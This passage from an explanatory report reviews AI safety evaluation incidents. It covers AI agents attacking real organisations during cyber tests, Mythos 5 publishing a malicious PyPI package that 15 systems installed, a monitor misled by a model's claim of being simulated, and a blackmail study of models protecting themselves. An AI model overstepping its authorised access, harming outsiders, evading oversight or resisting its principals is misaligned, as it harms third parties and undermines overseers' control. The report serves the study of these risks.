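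AISI also had an incident that month, when it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models with internet access. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The ten runs are about 8% of the total, but the runs were divided among several models, so 8% isn't the rate for any one of them. OpenAI points out that the agents had been told which systems were out of scope but not how they could use the open internet, and AISI accepts that this may have contributed.

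Anthropic searched its own records and found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. The final search covered about 481 million transcripts, but most came from settings where such an attack was unlikely or impossible, so the risk can't be taken to be four in 481 million. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the worst incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The search measured how often harm occurred across everything Anthropic ran, while the simulation measured how likely it was once the dangerous conditions were in place.

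In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted that the model believed this, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehavior by the models. It later withdrew that claim, saying it shouldn't have been so sure of what the model believed from what it wrote.

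Summerfield and colleagues had warned against reading too much into such statements. People usually take this warning as a reason to doubt alarming interpretations, but here the model's words made the incident look less alarming than it was. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring programs also missed the incident in a later test because it wrongly treated the environment as simulated, based on the model's reasoning.

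Anthropic restarted the models from points within the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs that the system was real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, became much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. These controlled comparisons show more about why the models acted than a single transcript could.

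A single good outcome can mislead as much as a single bad one. In one incident, an internal research model stopped an attack after it identified its target as real. Someone who read only that transcript might conclude that the model could be trusted to stop. But when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most cases.

These incidents weaken the objection that the blackmail study's harmful behavior appears only in contrived tests. As recently as December 2025, Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that none of the models AISI had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behavior. But the blackmail study was about models that turn against their employer to protect themselves or their goals. Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued any goal beyond the exercise they were given, which they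 sometimes tried to stop, or that they had tried to hide what they did. It attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning. The incidents are therefore good evidence that models will harm outsiders while pursuing an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that they have secret aims.

How much damage a reckless model can do depends on its skill. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weakness. Both succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

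A single successful run would have been enough to show that a model can break in under the test's conditions. Those conditions helped the attackers, since there were no human defenders, some Windows protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The models had also been told to break in, so their success shows how much harm such an attack might do, but not how often a model would start one unasked.
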